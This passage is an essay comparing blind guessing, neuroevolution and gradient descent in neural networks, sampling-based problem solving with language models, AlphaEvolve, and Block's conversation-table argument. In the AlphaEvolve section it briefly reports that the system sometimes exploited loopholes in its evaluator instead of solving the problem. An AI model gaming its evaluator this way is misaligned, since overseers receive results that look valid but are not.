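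The size of the weights makes no difference to guessing. A network of this kind gives each of the two possible answers a score and outputs the answer with the higher score. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles both scores, so the output stays the same.

The size of the weights makes a large difference to SGD, because the slope of the usual loss depends on how far the right answer is ahead. With a lead of 1, the slope with respect to the lead is about 0.27. If the weights in one layer are ten times as large, the same network has a lead of 10 and a slope of about 0.00005, roughly 6,000 times smaller. So SGD almost stopped once it had classified the training images correctly, even if a slight change to an image would still have reversed the network's answer.

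This criticism seems right, and it removes most of the evidence that the two methods perform equally. With a normal start, SGD makes 3.7 errors per hundred images and guessing makes 17.2. Guessing's accuracy of 82.8% is still far better than the 50% expected from coin tossing, so a blind draw from the settings that fit 16 images generalises considerably. The volume hypothesis explains part of the success of neural networks, but in this experiment it leaves a good deal unexplained.

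Peleg and Hein also used guessed networks as starting points for SGD. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved almost all of them on the test images. They ended up no better than networks trained from ordinary random weights. So with this little data, SGD reaches only a small part of the weight settings that fit the training images.

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks. Widening the layers improved the networks trained with SGD but had little effect on the guessed ones. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse, and those trained with SGD either got worse or stayed the same. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the network's structure. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do very well with enough data.

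SGD does not always find the best setting available either. The narrowest network generalised well when Peleg and Hein trained it on 400 images, so good settings for it must exist. Those settings also fit any small subset of the 400 images, but SGD did not find them when the network was trained on only a small subset.

### Width and depth in a solvable case

Experiments with a few small networks cannot establish what happens as networks grow. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved results for a simpler problem, matrix factorisation. The program has to recover a table of numbers from partial information about it, and it builds the table by multiplying tables of weights together. Depth is the number of tables it multiplies, and width is the size of the inner ones.

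They proved that guess and check generalises worse as networks get wider and better as networks get deeper. As far as they know, the width result is the first proof that guessing can be worse than gradient descent.

A two-by-two table shows why this happens. Suppose the top row is 1 and 2, and the bottom row is 3 and a blank. If every entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column, the blank must be 6. With a width of one, the program can only produce tables of this kind. Any weights that fit the three known entries therefore also give 6, so guess and check generalises perfectly.

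With a larger width, each entry is the sum of many such products, scaled down to keep its typical size the same. When the width is very large and the weights are random, the four entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Fitting three of them therefore provides no information about the fourth, and guess and check will fill the blank with a number near zero.

Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying random tables together tends to produce a table close to the row-times-column pattern. For tables of this size, each extra layer typically halves the departure from the pattern relative to the rest of the table, so after ten layers it is about a thousandth. A deep network with random weights that fits the three known entries will therefore put a number close to 6 in the blank.

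This helps only because 6 is the right answer. If the missing number were 10, the deep network would be wrong almost every time, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest. The proof shows that a network's structure can provide a useful preference without gradient descent, but also that enlarging the network can weaken that preference.

These results are the reverse of what Peleg and Hein found for image networks, where guessing did worse as depth increased but not as width increased. The two sets of results don't formally contradict each other, because the tasks are different and the theorems describe networks whose width or depth grows without limit. But neither set can safely be applied to networks in general.

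### Counting the solutions

Guess and check soon becomes impractical as the data grow. If a network chose among ten answers at random for each of 600 images, it would get them all right once in 10^600 attempts on average. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) avoided this problem by estimating how many networks fit the data and what test accuracy they have, instead of finding one by guessing.

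They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which made the number of possible networks finite. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to move from network to network by flipping the signs of a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps an estimate, *g*, of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a combination it estimates to be rarer, and accepts other moves with probability *g*(current combination) / *g*(proposed combination).

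After each step, the program raises its estimate for its current combination, which makes it less likely to return there. When it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. It then makes the adjustments smaller and repeats the process to refine the estimates. With 300 and 600 training images, this took between 274 and 645 hours per network.

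The number of networks that fit every training image peaks at one test accuracy and falls steeply on both sides, so guess and check would almost certainly produce a network close to that peak. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent for random sampling, ordinary gradient descent and SGD, in that order. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST of pictures of clothing, each with ten categories.

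| Images | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
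| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

On average, gradient descent is 27 percentage points ahead of random sampling with 30 examples, 14 points ahead with 300 and 11 points ahead with 600. For SGD, the leads are 23, 10 and 8 points. The lead is smaller with 600 examples than with 30 in all twelve comparisons, but it grows between 300 and 600 in four of them. Some of this may be noise, since the accuracy of the trained networks often varies by several points between runs.

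Pakman and colleagues think the trend reconciles two earlier findings. Peleg and Hein used very little data and found a large advantage for SGD. Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that typical networks with a low training loss often generalised as well as carefully trained ones, or better.

The reconciliation is plausible, but percentage points may exaggerate how much gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more data, because all the methods improve and accuracy cannot rise above 100%. The trend is less clear in the ratio of errors. On the clothing images, random sampling makes 1.5 to 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 1.2 to 1.6 times as many with 600. On the digits, the ratio rises from 1.6–1.7 to 1.9–2.2, so the advantage there shrinks only when measured in percentage points.

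Pakman and colleagues also used only 600 images, far fewer than people normally use, and weights of +1 or −1 instead of ordinary ones. They say that they were not trying to model large-scale training. Their results don't settle how network size affects guessing either. Random sampling did better with the wider network than with the base network in five of six cases, and better with the deeper network than with the base network in three of six. Greater width usually helped guessing in this study, while one other study found it harmless and another found it harmful.

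### Why a blind guess can generalise

Pakman and colleagues also describe a general argument that guess and check should work. Suppose each draw has probability *p* of producing the right rule. Guess and check then needs at most about 1/*p* draws on average, but a bad rule could pass the test first.

A rule that is wrong in 10% of cases gets 200 random examples right with probability 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. If *p* is one in a million, guess and check makes about a million draws at most, so the chance that it stops at a rule this bad is below about 7 in 10,000. With only 100 examples, a million draws could include about 27 rules this bad that pass, so the calculation no longer guarantees a good rule.

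Guessing is therefore reliable when random networks produce the right rule often enough, given the amount of data. They produce some rules much more often than others, and these tend to be simple, because many different weight settings produce the same simple rule. Pakman and colleagues consider this bias toward simplicity the real explanation, and the large volume of good solutions a consequence of it.

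They add that how well a network generalises also depends on the test, so any claim about the volume of good solutions is partly a claim about the problems people give networks.

### The cost of guessing

Even if almost every setting that fits the data generalises, finding one by guessing may be hopeless, because the number of guesses needed depends on what share of all possible settings fit. The volume hypothesis concerns how many of the settings that fit also generalise, which can be 99% even when only one in 10^1000 of all possible settings fits.

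The number of attempts that guessing needs rises quickly even in the small experiments. If a network's answers were coin tosses, it would fit 16 images of two kinds once in 65,536 attempts and 32 images once in 4.3 billion, because doubling the number of images squares the expected number of attempts. Peleg and Hein ran SGD for 60 passes through the data with two images per step, so doubling the images from 16 to 32 only doubled the number of steps, from 480 to 960.

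Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, made an estimate for a language model. Pythia 31M is a small one, with about 31 million weights. They put the probability of drawing a network that behaves like the trained model, from the distribution of its starting weights, at about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). This is one in a number with 360 million zeros, or about as likely as picking out one particular atom from the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. (Drawing many answers from a network that is already trained is a different kind of guessing, and can be much cheaper.)

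A network counts as behaving like the trained model if its predictions differ from the model's by less than 0.01 nats on average, a nat being a unit for comparing probabilities. At that limit, the network assigns each word of text written by the trained model a probability about 1% lower, on average, than the model does.

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability by starting from the trained weights, moving in a random direction until the predictions changed too much, and recording the distance. They calculated the volume of the surrounding region from many such distances. With millions of dimensions, however, most of the volume lies in rare directions in which the weights can change a lot with little effect, and random directions nearly always miss these. The simplest version of the method therefore underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved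 it by favouring the flatter directions, but they don't know how close the new estimate is to the true value.

A rough check suggests that the estimate may still be far off. If a computer stores each of the 31 million weights in 16 bits, random bits would reproduce the file exactly about once in 10^(1.5 × 10^8) attempts. The estimate gives a vastly lower probability for a mere close match. Either the estimate is much too low, or training moved the weights to values that the starting distribution hardly ever produces.

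The estimate also covers only the region around one network, although many others behave identically. For example, a layer's 1,000 interchangeable units can be reordered in about 10^2,568 ways without changing what the network does. Counting these reorderings would hardly change an exponent of 360 million. Relaxing the limit from 0.01 to 1 nat would reduce the exponent only to about 330 million, by the scaling that Scherlis and Belrose found. Nobody knows how much probability to add for networks that predict text equally well in a quite different way, so the estimate is not the probability of guessing a useful language model.

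None of this counts against the volume hypothesis itself, and the same study contains some evidence for it. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network to fit its training images while doing badly on a separate set. The region around this network was smaller than that around a normally trained one, as the hypothesis predicts. But they reject the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training selects each setting with a probability that depends only on its starting probability and its loss. They prefer a weaker version, in which this rule applies to whole regions of good settings but not to the settings within a region.

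### Mutation and selection on weights

Guess and check discards everything when a trial fails. Neuroevolution keeps the current network and makes small random changes to it, so it is a form of cumulative selection. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) showed that a simple version of neuroevolution becomes equivalent to gradient descent with added noise as the changes become very small.

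In this version, each trial changes every weight by a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the error does not rise, the program keeps the new weights. Otherwise it restores the old ones. The program has only one network at any time, so the result does not depend on competition within a population.

The bakery program shows how blind changes can follow a slope. When both prices are too low, a mutation helps if it raises their sum. About half of all mutations do, and the program rejects the rest. Of those it keeps, about half raise the loaf's price more than the bun's, and the others do the reverse. On average, the two prices therefore rise by the same amount, as they do under gradient descent.

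In general, Whitelam and colleagues found that the average change in a weight per trial is

−(σ / √(2π)) × slope for that weight / overall steepness,

where the overall steepness is the square root of the sum of all the squared slopes. On average, each trial moves the network about 0.4σ straight downhill. This is the same as gradient descent with steps of a fixed length.

They also considered a more lenient rule, which accepts an increase of Δ in the error with probability e^(−βΔ), where a larger β means stricter selection. The average change is then −(βσ²/2) × slope, which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

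Both formulas are exact only as σ approaches zero, so Whitelam and colleagues tested them with mutations of realistic size. They trained a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights to reproduce a wave. The final weights, averaged over 100 runs of neuroevolution, were almost identical to those from gradient descent. With larger mutations, the networks could still learn, but their averaged weights no longer matched those from gradient descent. With very large mutations, the networks could not learn.

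The two methods match only on average, so a single run can end with a different result. In the bakery, raising the price of a loaf and lowering the price of a bun by the same amount leaves the training error unchanged, so selection doesn't stop the prices from drifting in opposite directions. If each mutation changes the prices by about a penny, the program needs about 350 trials to fit the order, and by then its price for a loaf is typically about 9p away from £1. Mutations a tenth as large reduce this to about 3p but take ten times as many trials. Whitelam and colleagues say that networks produced by the two methods should generalise equally well, which holds in the limit of very small mutations but only roughly for a single run with mutations of ordinary size.

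Gradient descent also needs far less computation to make the same progress. It calculates the slope of the error for all the weights together, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. A mutation changes all the weights at random, and in a large network hardly any of that change is in the direction that reduces the error. If the error has the shape of a round bowl and the mutations have the best possible size, neuroevolution needs about 2.5 trials per weight to make as much progress as one good step of gradient descent. That is around 18,500 trials for the network with 7,489 weights and 77 million for one the size of Pythia 31M.

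These figures are only a guide, because real error surfaces are not round bowls. But even if training takes 100,000 steps, the total for the larger network is about 8 × 10^12 trials. That is a lot of trials, but the number has only 13 digits, while the estimate for guessing has 360 million digits. In the amount of computation it needs, blind mutation with selection is much closer to gradient descent than to blind guessing.

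### Where gradient descent belongs

Guess and check, neuroevolution and gradient descent are all optimisers in the broad sense if they run long enough to reach a low training error reliably. The first two make blind trials, but the steps of gradient descent are not blind, because the error determines their direction.

Whether gradient descent has foresight is less clear. A slope predicts the effect of a very small change, so the method arguably has foresight of one very small step. Neuroevolution produces the same average movement without predicting anything, by trying a change and undoing it if it fails. The prediction therefore saves trials but doesn't change the average destination. Neither method represents where later steps will lead, and both can reach a dead end, as hill climbing can.

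If the mutations were small enough, someone with only the finished weights could not tell whether guessing or gradient descent had produced them. With a record of the search they could tell immediately, because guessing tries millions of changes and rejects many of them, while gradient descent calculates each step and takes it. What the networks can do is therefore not a good reason to call a trained network the product of intelligence and an evolved one the product of chance.

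The equivalence applies much less directly to natural selection. A single mutation in DNA can have a large effect, what counts as fit changes over time, and organisms in a population compete and exchange genes. The history of life is also a single run, and in some of Whitelam and colleagues' simulations with lenient selection, single runs looked little like gradient descent.

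## Language models that solve problems by many attempts

Guessing many answers with a trained language model can be a good way to solve a problem, although guessing the model's weights from scratch is hopeless. The model writes by picking each next word, or part of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Even if most of its answers are wrong, one in a hundred may be right.

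Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 2%, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so pass@100 is about 87%. For a set of problems, researchers take the average of each problem's pass@*k*. The average success rate alone does not determine this figure. A model that always solves one problem in 50 and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 2%, but its pass@100 is only 2%.

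A pass@100 of 87% is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right. A user gets a right answer that often only if she can recognise it. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, she gets about two right answers and 98 wrong ones. A programmer can run each candidate program on test cases, but nobody has a quick test for a medical diagnosis or a forecast. Taking a vote works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 2% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

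The checker also has to be very accurate. Suppose 2% of attempts are right, and the checker passes all of them along with 1% of the wrong ones. Then 2 / (2 + 0.98), or about 67%, of the answers it passes are right, so a user who accepts the first answer that passes will be wrong about one time in three.

### Base models and reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@*k* in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to investigate whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. They started with base models, which have learned only to predict text. In the kind of reinforcement learning they studied, the model answers each training problem several times, a checker marks the answers right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Many people expected models trained this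 way to discover new ways of reasoning, much as game-playing programs had discovered new strategies.

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They used six sets of maths problems, from school arithmetic to competition questions. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved more problems on every set. On the Minerva set, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the share of training problems that a model solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

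A made-up case shows how a trained model can lead when attempts are few and its base model can lead when they are many. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. Training produces a version that has a 50% chance on four-fifths of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained version solves 40% of the problems on average and the base model solves 2%. After 80 attempts they are about level, and after 100 the base model has solved 87% and the trained version 80%.

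This pattern is unsurprising given the training method. In the run just described, the model gave eight answers to each problem. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, all eight answers will be wrong more than 99% of the time, and training then has no right answer to make more likely. The Avida populations that earned a reward only for the hardest function had the same difficulty.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes models find right answers more efficiently but does not extend what they can solve. When a model learned from a stronger model's worked answers, its pass@*k* rose at every *k* they tested, which supports using pass@*k* to judge whether training extends what a model can solve. They also found that a base model gave high probability to its trained version's answers, although this comparison covered only two problems.

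The efficiency is still valuable. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts, rather than one in a hundred, needs on average one-fiftieth as many attempts to find a solution. It is also much more useful to someone who has no way to check the answers.

### Wrong reasoning and longer training

A right answer to a maths problem may come from wrong reasoning. One of the six sets comes from AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guesser with 1,024 attempts would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right number at least once. If base models guess more than trained ones, their lead at large *k* may be partly luck.

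Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school arithmetic set, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, excluding one ambiguous problem for the base model, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. So the base model can solve hard problems by sound reasoning, but the samples are too small to show how much of its lead would remain if only sound solutions counted.

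The results for programming are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The same crossing of the curves appeared there, and also in problems with images. (In these two areas, the comparison was with models that had already learned to follow instructions, not with pure base models.)

Another reply is that the training was too short or badly arranged. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could eventually beat the base model. When they increased the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, pass@*k* improved slightly, but the base model still finished ahead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum is a planned sequence of training problems, usually from easy to hard. In principle, this could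 work for the same reason that rewarding simpler functions worked in Avida. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model will start to produce right answers that training can reinforce.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "beyond the base model" depends on *k*, the number of attempts allowed. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all of 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time, so failing them all doesn't prove that it can't solve the problem. Yue and colleagues point out that even typing words at random would eventually solve any problem. The claim that training adds nothing new is therefore meaningful only for a practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' results apply to models of up to 32 billion weights and to the training available in early 2025, so they don't establish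 a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

### Random changes to a trained model

If a base model already contains most of the ability, even a very crude search might bring it out. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried guess and check on the weights again, but started from a trained model. They made up to 5,000 altered copies of the model, each by adding a small random number to every weight, and scored each copy on a few example problems. They kept the best 50 and combined their answers to new problems by vote.

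They measure how easy the search is by the probability that a random change raises the score by at least some margin *m*:

δ(*m*) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + *m*],

where θ is the list of trained weights and ε the random change. In the Qwen2.5 family, this probability rises with the size of the model. The method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning given the same amount of training computation, although its 50 votes make each answer more expensive and the reinforcement-trained models usually answered only once. When those models voted too, the gap shrank. Without earlier training the method scored close to zero at every size, and it also failed on a very small trained model.

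Some of the improvement was superficial. On school arithmetic, voting among altered versions of a 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7% accuracy. About 19 percentage points of this came from questions where the original model gave the right number in a form the checker rejected. Another 12 points came from questions the original model had got wrong.

Gan and Isola attribute the gains to specialists that surround a large trained model, each better at some tasks and worse at others. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains without changing any weights. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Dufour and colleagues added a random number to each word's score, kept the same numbers for every question, and then selected and voted as before. The table shows the percentage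 of questions one 7-billion-weight model answered correctly. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, MATH-500 is a set of maths problems, and USPTO is a task of classifying chemical reactions.

| Task | One answer | Vote only | Random weights, selection and vote | Random word scores, selection and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
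| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 42.7 |

On Countdown, the entire gain comes from voting among ordinary answers. Selection helps more on the chemistry task and with weaker models. But in a related run, Dufour and colleagues found that changing the word scores worked well on the chemistry task because the model chose the most common class more often, which isn't really a new skill in chemistry.

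They show that the results can be explained without specialists near the trained weights, though such specialists may still exist. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes at each of several sizes on a range of models, and for some models this random search found no better version.

### AlphaEvolve

None of these methods builds on its own successes during the search. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that joins a language model's proposals to selection by an automatic evaluator. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very simple, and code that scores any program. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

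1. It picks a program from its database as the parent, and some others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any advice from the user.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score.

The database favours high scores but also preserves variety, so the search doesn't get stuck improving a single idea. This is cumulative selection, with a language model in place of random mutation.

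Its best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers into a third. For tables with four rows and four columns, the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve found one with 48, which also works for complex numbers. People can apply such a method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger table, and for tables 1,024 numbers wide the saving over Strassen's method grows to about 10%. (Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but only for a special arithmetic with two numbers or in forms that cannot be applied repeatedly.)

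The method with 48 multiplications came from gradient descent with many random starting points, run by a program produced by selection among a language model's suggestions. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve an ordinary gradient-descent program for finding such methods, and AlphaEvolve improved it. The changes they describe took 15 successive mutations. Some added random noise to the search, and others penalised numbers that were far from a whole or half number.

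Novikov and colleagues tested what each part of the system contributes by removing parts one at a time. They used matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. One version gave the language model the same starting program every time, which turns the search into guess and check. It did worse than the full system for the same amount of computation. So did a version without background information in the prompt and, on matrix multiplication, a version that used only a small language model. They ran each version three times on two kinds of problem, so the results are good evidence that building on earlier programs can help, but not that it usually does.

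### Plain sampling on the same budget

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Because AlphaEvolve is not publicly available, they compared two simple baselines with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, and gave each method $20 per problem. The first baseline repeatedly asked a language model for programs and kept the best. The second asked for a batch of programs, then showed the model a random few of those that had run without errors and asked for another batch. It ignored the programs' scores until the end.

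Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with batches did so on six. The table gives four examples. The circle problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and the triangle problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The uncertainty problem, from mathematical analysis, is the only one of the four where a lower score is better.

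| Problem | Plain sampling | Batches | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Triangles | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The AlphaEvolve column is not a fair comparison, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger, while the other methods used newer language models. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may account for some of the differences.

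Even so, these results suggest that the elaborate machinery doesn't account for most of the success on such problems. The kissing number is the exception, since none of the $20 searches came near 593, one more than the previous record. Cumulative selection should help there because good solutions extend earlier constructions, but it was not enough by itself at this budget. ShinkaEvolve, which also builds on earlier programs, did worst of all. The details of a system can matter too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open system beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets, although this report comes from the other system's developers.

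How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search. On the original uncertainty problem, every system improved the earlier record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three of their methods reached 0.3482. On the circle problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs when the prompt was full of expert hints, and in one of three runs without them.

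AlphaEvolve depends on its users in the same way. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran it on 67 problems and found that it always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. In one case they told it only that a construction of a certain size was possible, and it immediately found much better constructions than before. They needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

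Part of that work is closing loopholes in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system sometimes exploited them instead of solving the problem, for instance when the evaluator checked a condition only at certain points. A large search makes this more likely because each attempt is another chance to find a loophole.

A noisy evaluator also favours lucky candidates, as fund rankings favour lucky funds. Gideoni and colleagues compared searches for the best way to combine several language-model calls on competition maths. The searches scored each candidate on only a few runs, and the winners did much worse on new problems. All the winners scored lower than a simple majority vote, which required no search.

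### How blind are the attempts?

A language model's proposals are not blind in the way that mutations are. Even a model that solves a problem in only 2% of its attempts does far better than random typing, which would hardly ever produce a program that runs at all. Georgiev and colleagues likewise say that AlphaEvolve's mutations "are not random character flips". Campbell would have traced the model's advantage to earlier blind trials, but it came most directly from gradient descent on text that people wrote.

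The answer also depends on the baseline. A hundred samples from a language model are an extremely efficient search compared with a monkey typing at random, but compared with single answers from the same model they are guess and check, because the hundredth answer is no better informed than the first. AlphaEvolve's later proposals do depend on the scores of earlier ones, which are included in the prompt. Gan and Isola's changes to the weights are fully blind, because the random numbers have nothing to do with the task. These changes work only because the starting weights are so good, and on some tasks most random changes improve the score.

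Better proposals don't always make a better search. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive language model with a cheap one on a fairly simple problem. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but cost 15 to 30 times less per word, so it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using both models sometimes worked better than using the expensive one alone, perhaps because the cheap one added variety.

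Unlike mutations, AlphaEvolve's proposals can also come with a description of their expected benefit before any test. One change to the matrix program carries the comment "Add a small amount of gradient noise to help with exploration". This looks like foresight, but a model trained on a lot of code could write a suitable comment whether or not the expected benefit influenced the change.

### Tracing a finished program

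The 48-multiplication method is a list of numbers, and anyone can check that it works without knowing where it came from. Very different searches produce such lists. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) starts from a working method and repeatedly rewrites randomly chosen pairs of its multiplications so that the result stays the same. Sometimes a rewrite makes one multiplication unnecessary, and the search continues from the shorter method. This search is blind variation with selection and uses no language model.

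These approaches can also be combined. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) started some of its random searches from AlphaEvolve's methods. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) used algebra to turn AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method into one that needs no complex numbers. Someone with only the final list could not tell which of these steps came from a language model, a random walk or a mathematician.

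The program that found the list has sensible variable names and comments, which rule out random typing, though a person could have written them too. They don't show how many attempts came before. A language model might have written the same program at the first attempt, after a thousand independent samples, or after 15 rounds of selection. AlphaEvolve's database would show which of these happened, because it stores the programs the system tried along with their scores.

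Even a complete record of the search does not show what the language model had learned in training. On one four-dimensional geometry problem, AlphaEvolve produced a construction that agreed with a published one almost everywhere. Georgiev and colleagues had not given it the paper, and they consider this a great example of finding deep structure. But the paper, or something based on it, may have been in the model's training data, in which case the system was partly reproducing a solution that mathematicians had found.

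## Equal behaviour from different mechanisms

A machine could in principle hold an hour's intelligent conversation entirely from memory. The computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned the idea briefly in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block worked it out in detail in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block used the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both hidden, and tries to tell which is which.

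People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list them all and keep the ones in which one side's contributions make sense. Block's machine stores this list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth.

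Block's machine does well on nearly all the evidence that Ryle would have collected about a marksman. It succeeds repeatedly, copes with whatever the judge says, and can explain its earlier remarks, because its list of replies includes sensible explanations. The judge learns nothing by changing the conditions, because the programmers prepared for every change. Yet according to Block, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, it does so because a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list.

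### What Block concludes

Block argues against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He thinks this form of behaviourism escapes the usual objections. Pain is hard to define by behaviour because paralysed people can feel it without showing it, and actors can hide or fake it. But someone who cannot move, or who pretends to be stupid, still has the capacity to respond sensibly, and it is hard to see how anybody could fake that capacity perfectly without being intelligent.

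Block's machine can respond as an intelligent system would, but it has no intelligence, so this capacity is not enough to make a system intelligent. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, a view Block calls psychologism. It implies that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them were intelligent.

Psychologism doesn't require all intelligent beings to think alike. Block says that if Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent because their minds worked on different principles. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour does not count as intelligence.

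The argument relies on the judgement that the machine is unintelligent, and a critic might say that Block is simply redefining "intelligent". Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's moves in his game against the second, and the second's replies in his game against the first. He is bound to score one point out of two, but nobody who knew his method would take this as evidence of skill. People already discount a performance that only repeats someone else's intelligence.

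Block holds that a machine can be intelligent even though people programmed it. If they equipped it to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents did to produce it.

Other critics think that behaviour does distinguish the machine from an intelligent speaker. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not the nature of its processes. Block himself considers two behavioural differences. The machine cannot discuss anything that happened after the team finished the list, but neither could an intelligent castaway discuss recent events. It also cannot respond once the hour is up, but the team could write a list for a test of any given length, and people can't converse forever either, because they die.

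One reply is that a person with unlimited lifespan and memory could talk indefinitely, while the machine could not. Block accepts this but says that anyone who makes this reply concedes his point, because deciding which limits to ignore requires a theory of the mechanisms inside the person. That seems right. Nobody can observe a 500-year conversation, so any claim about how it would go depends on a view of what produces it.

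### How long a table could last

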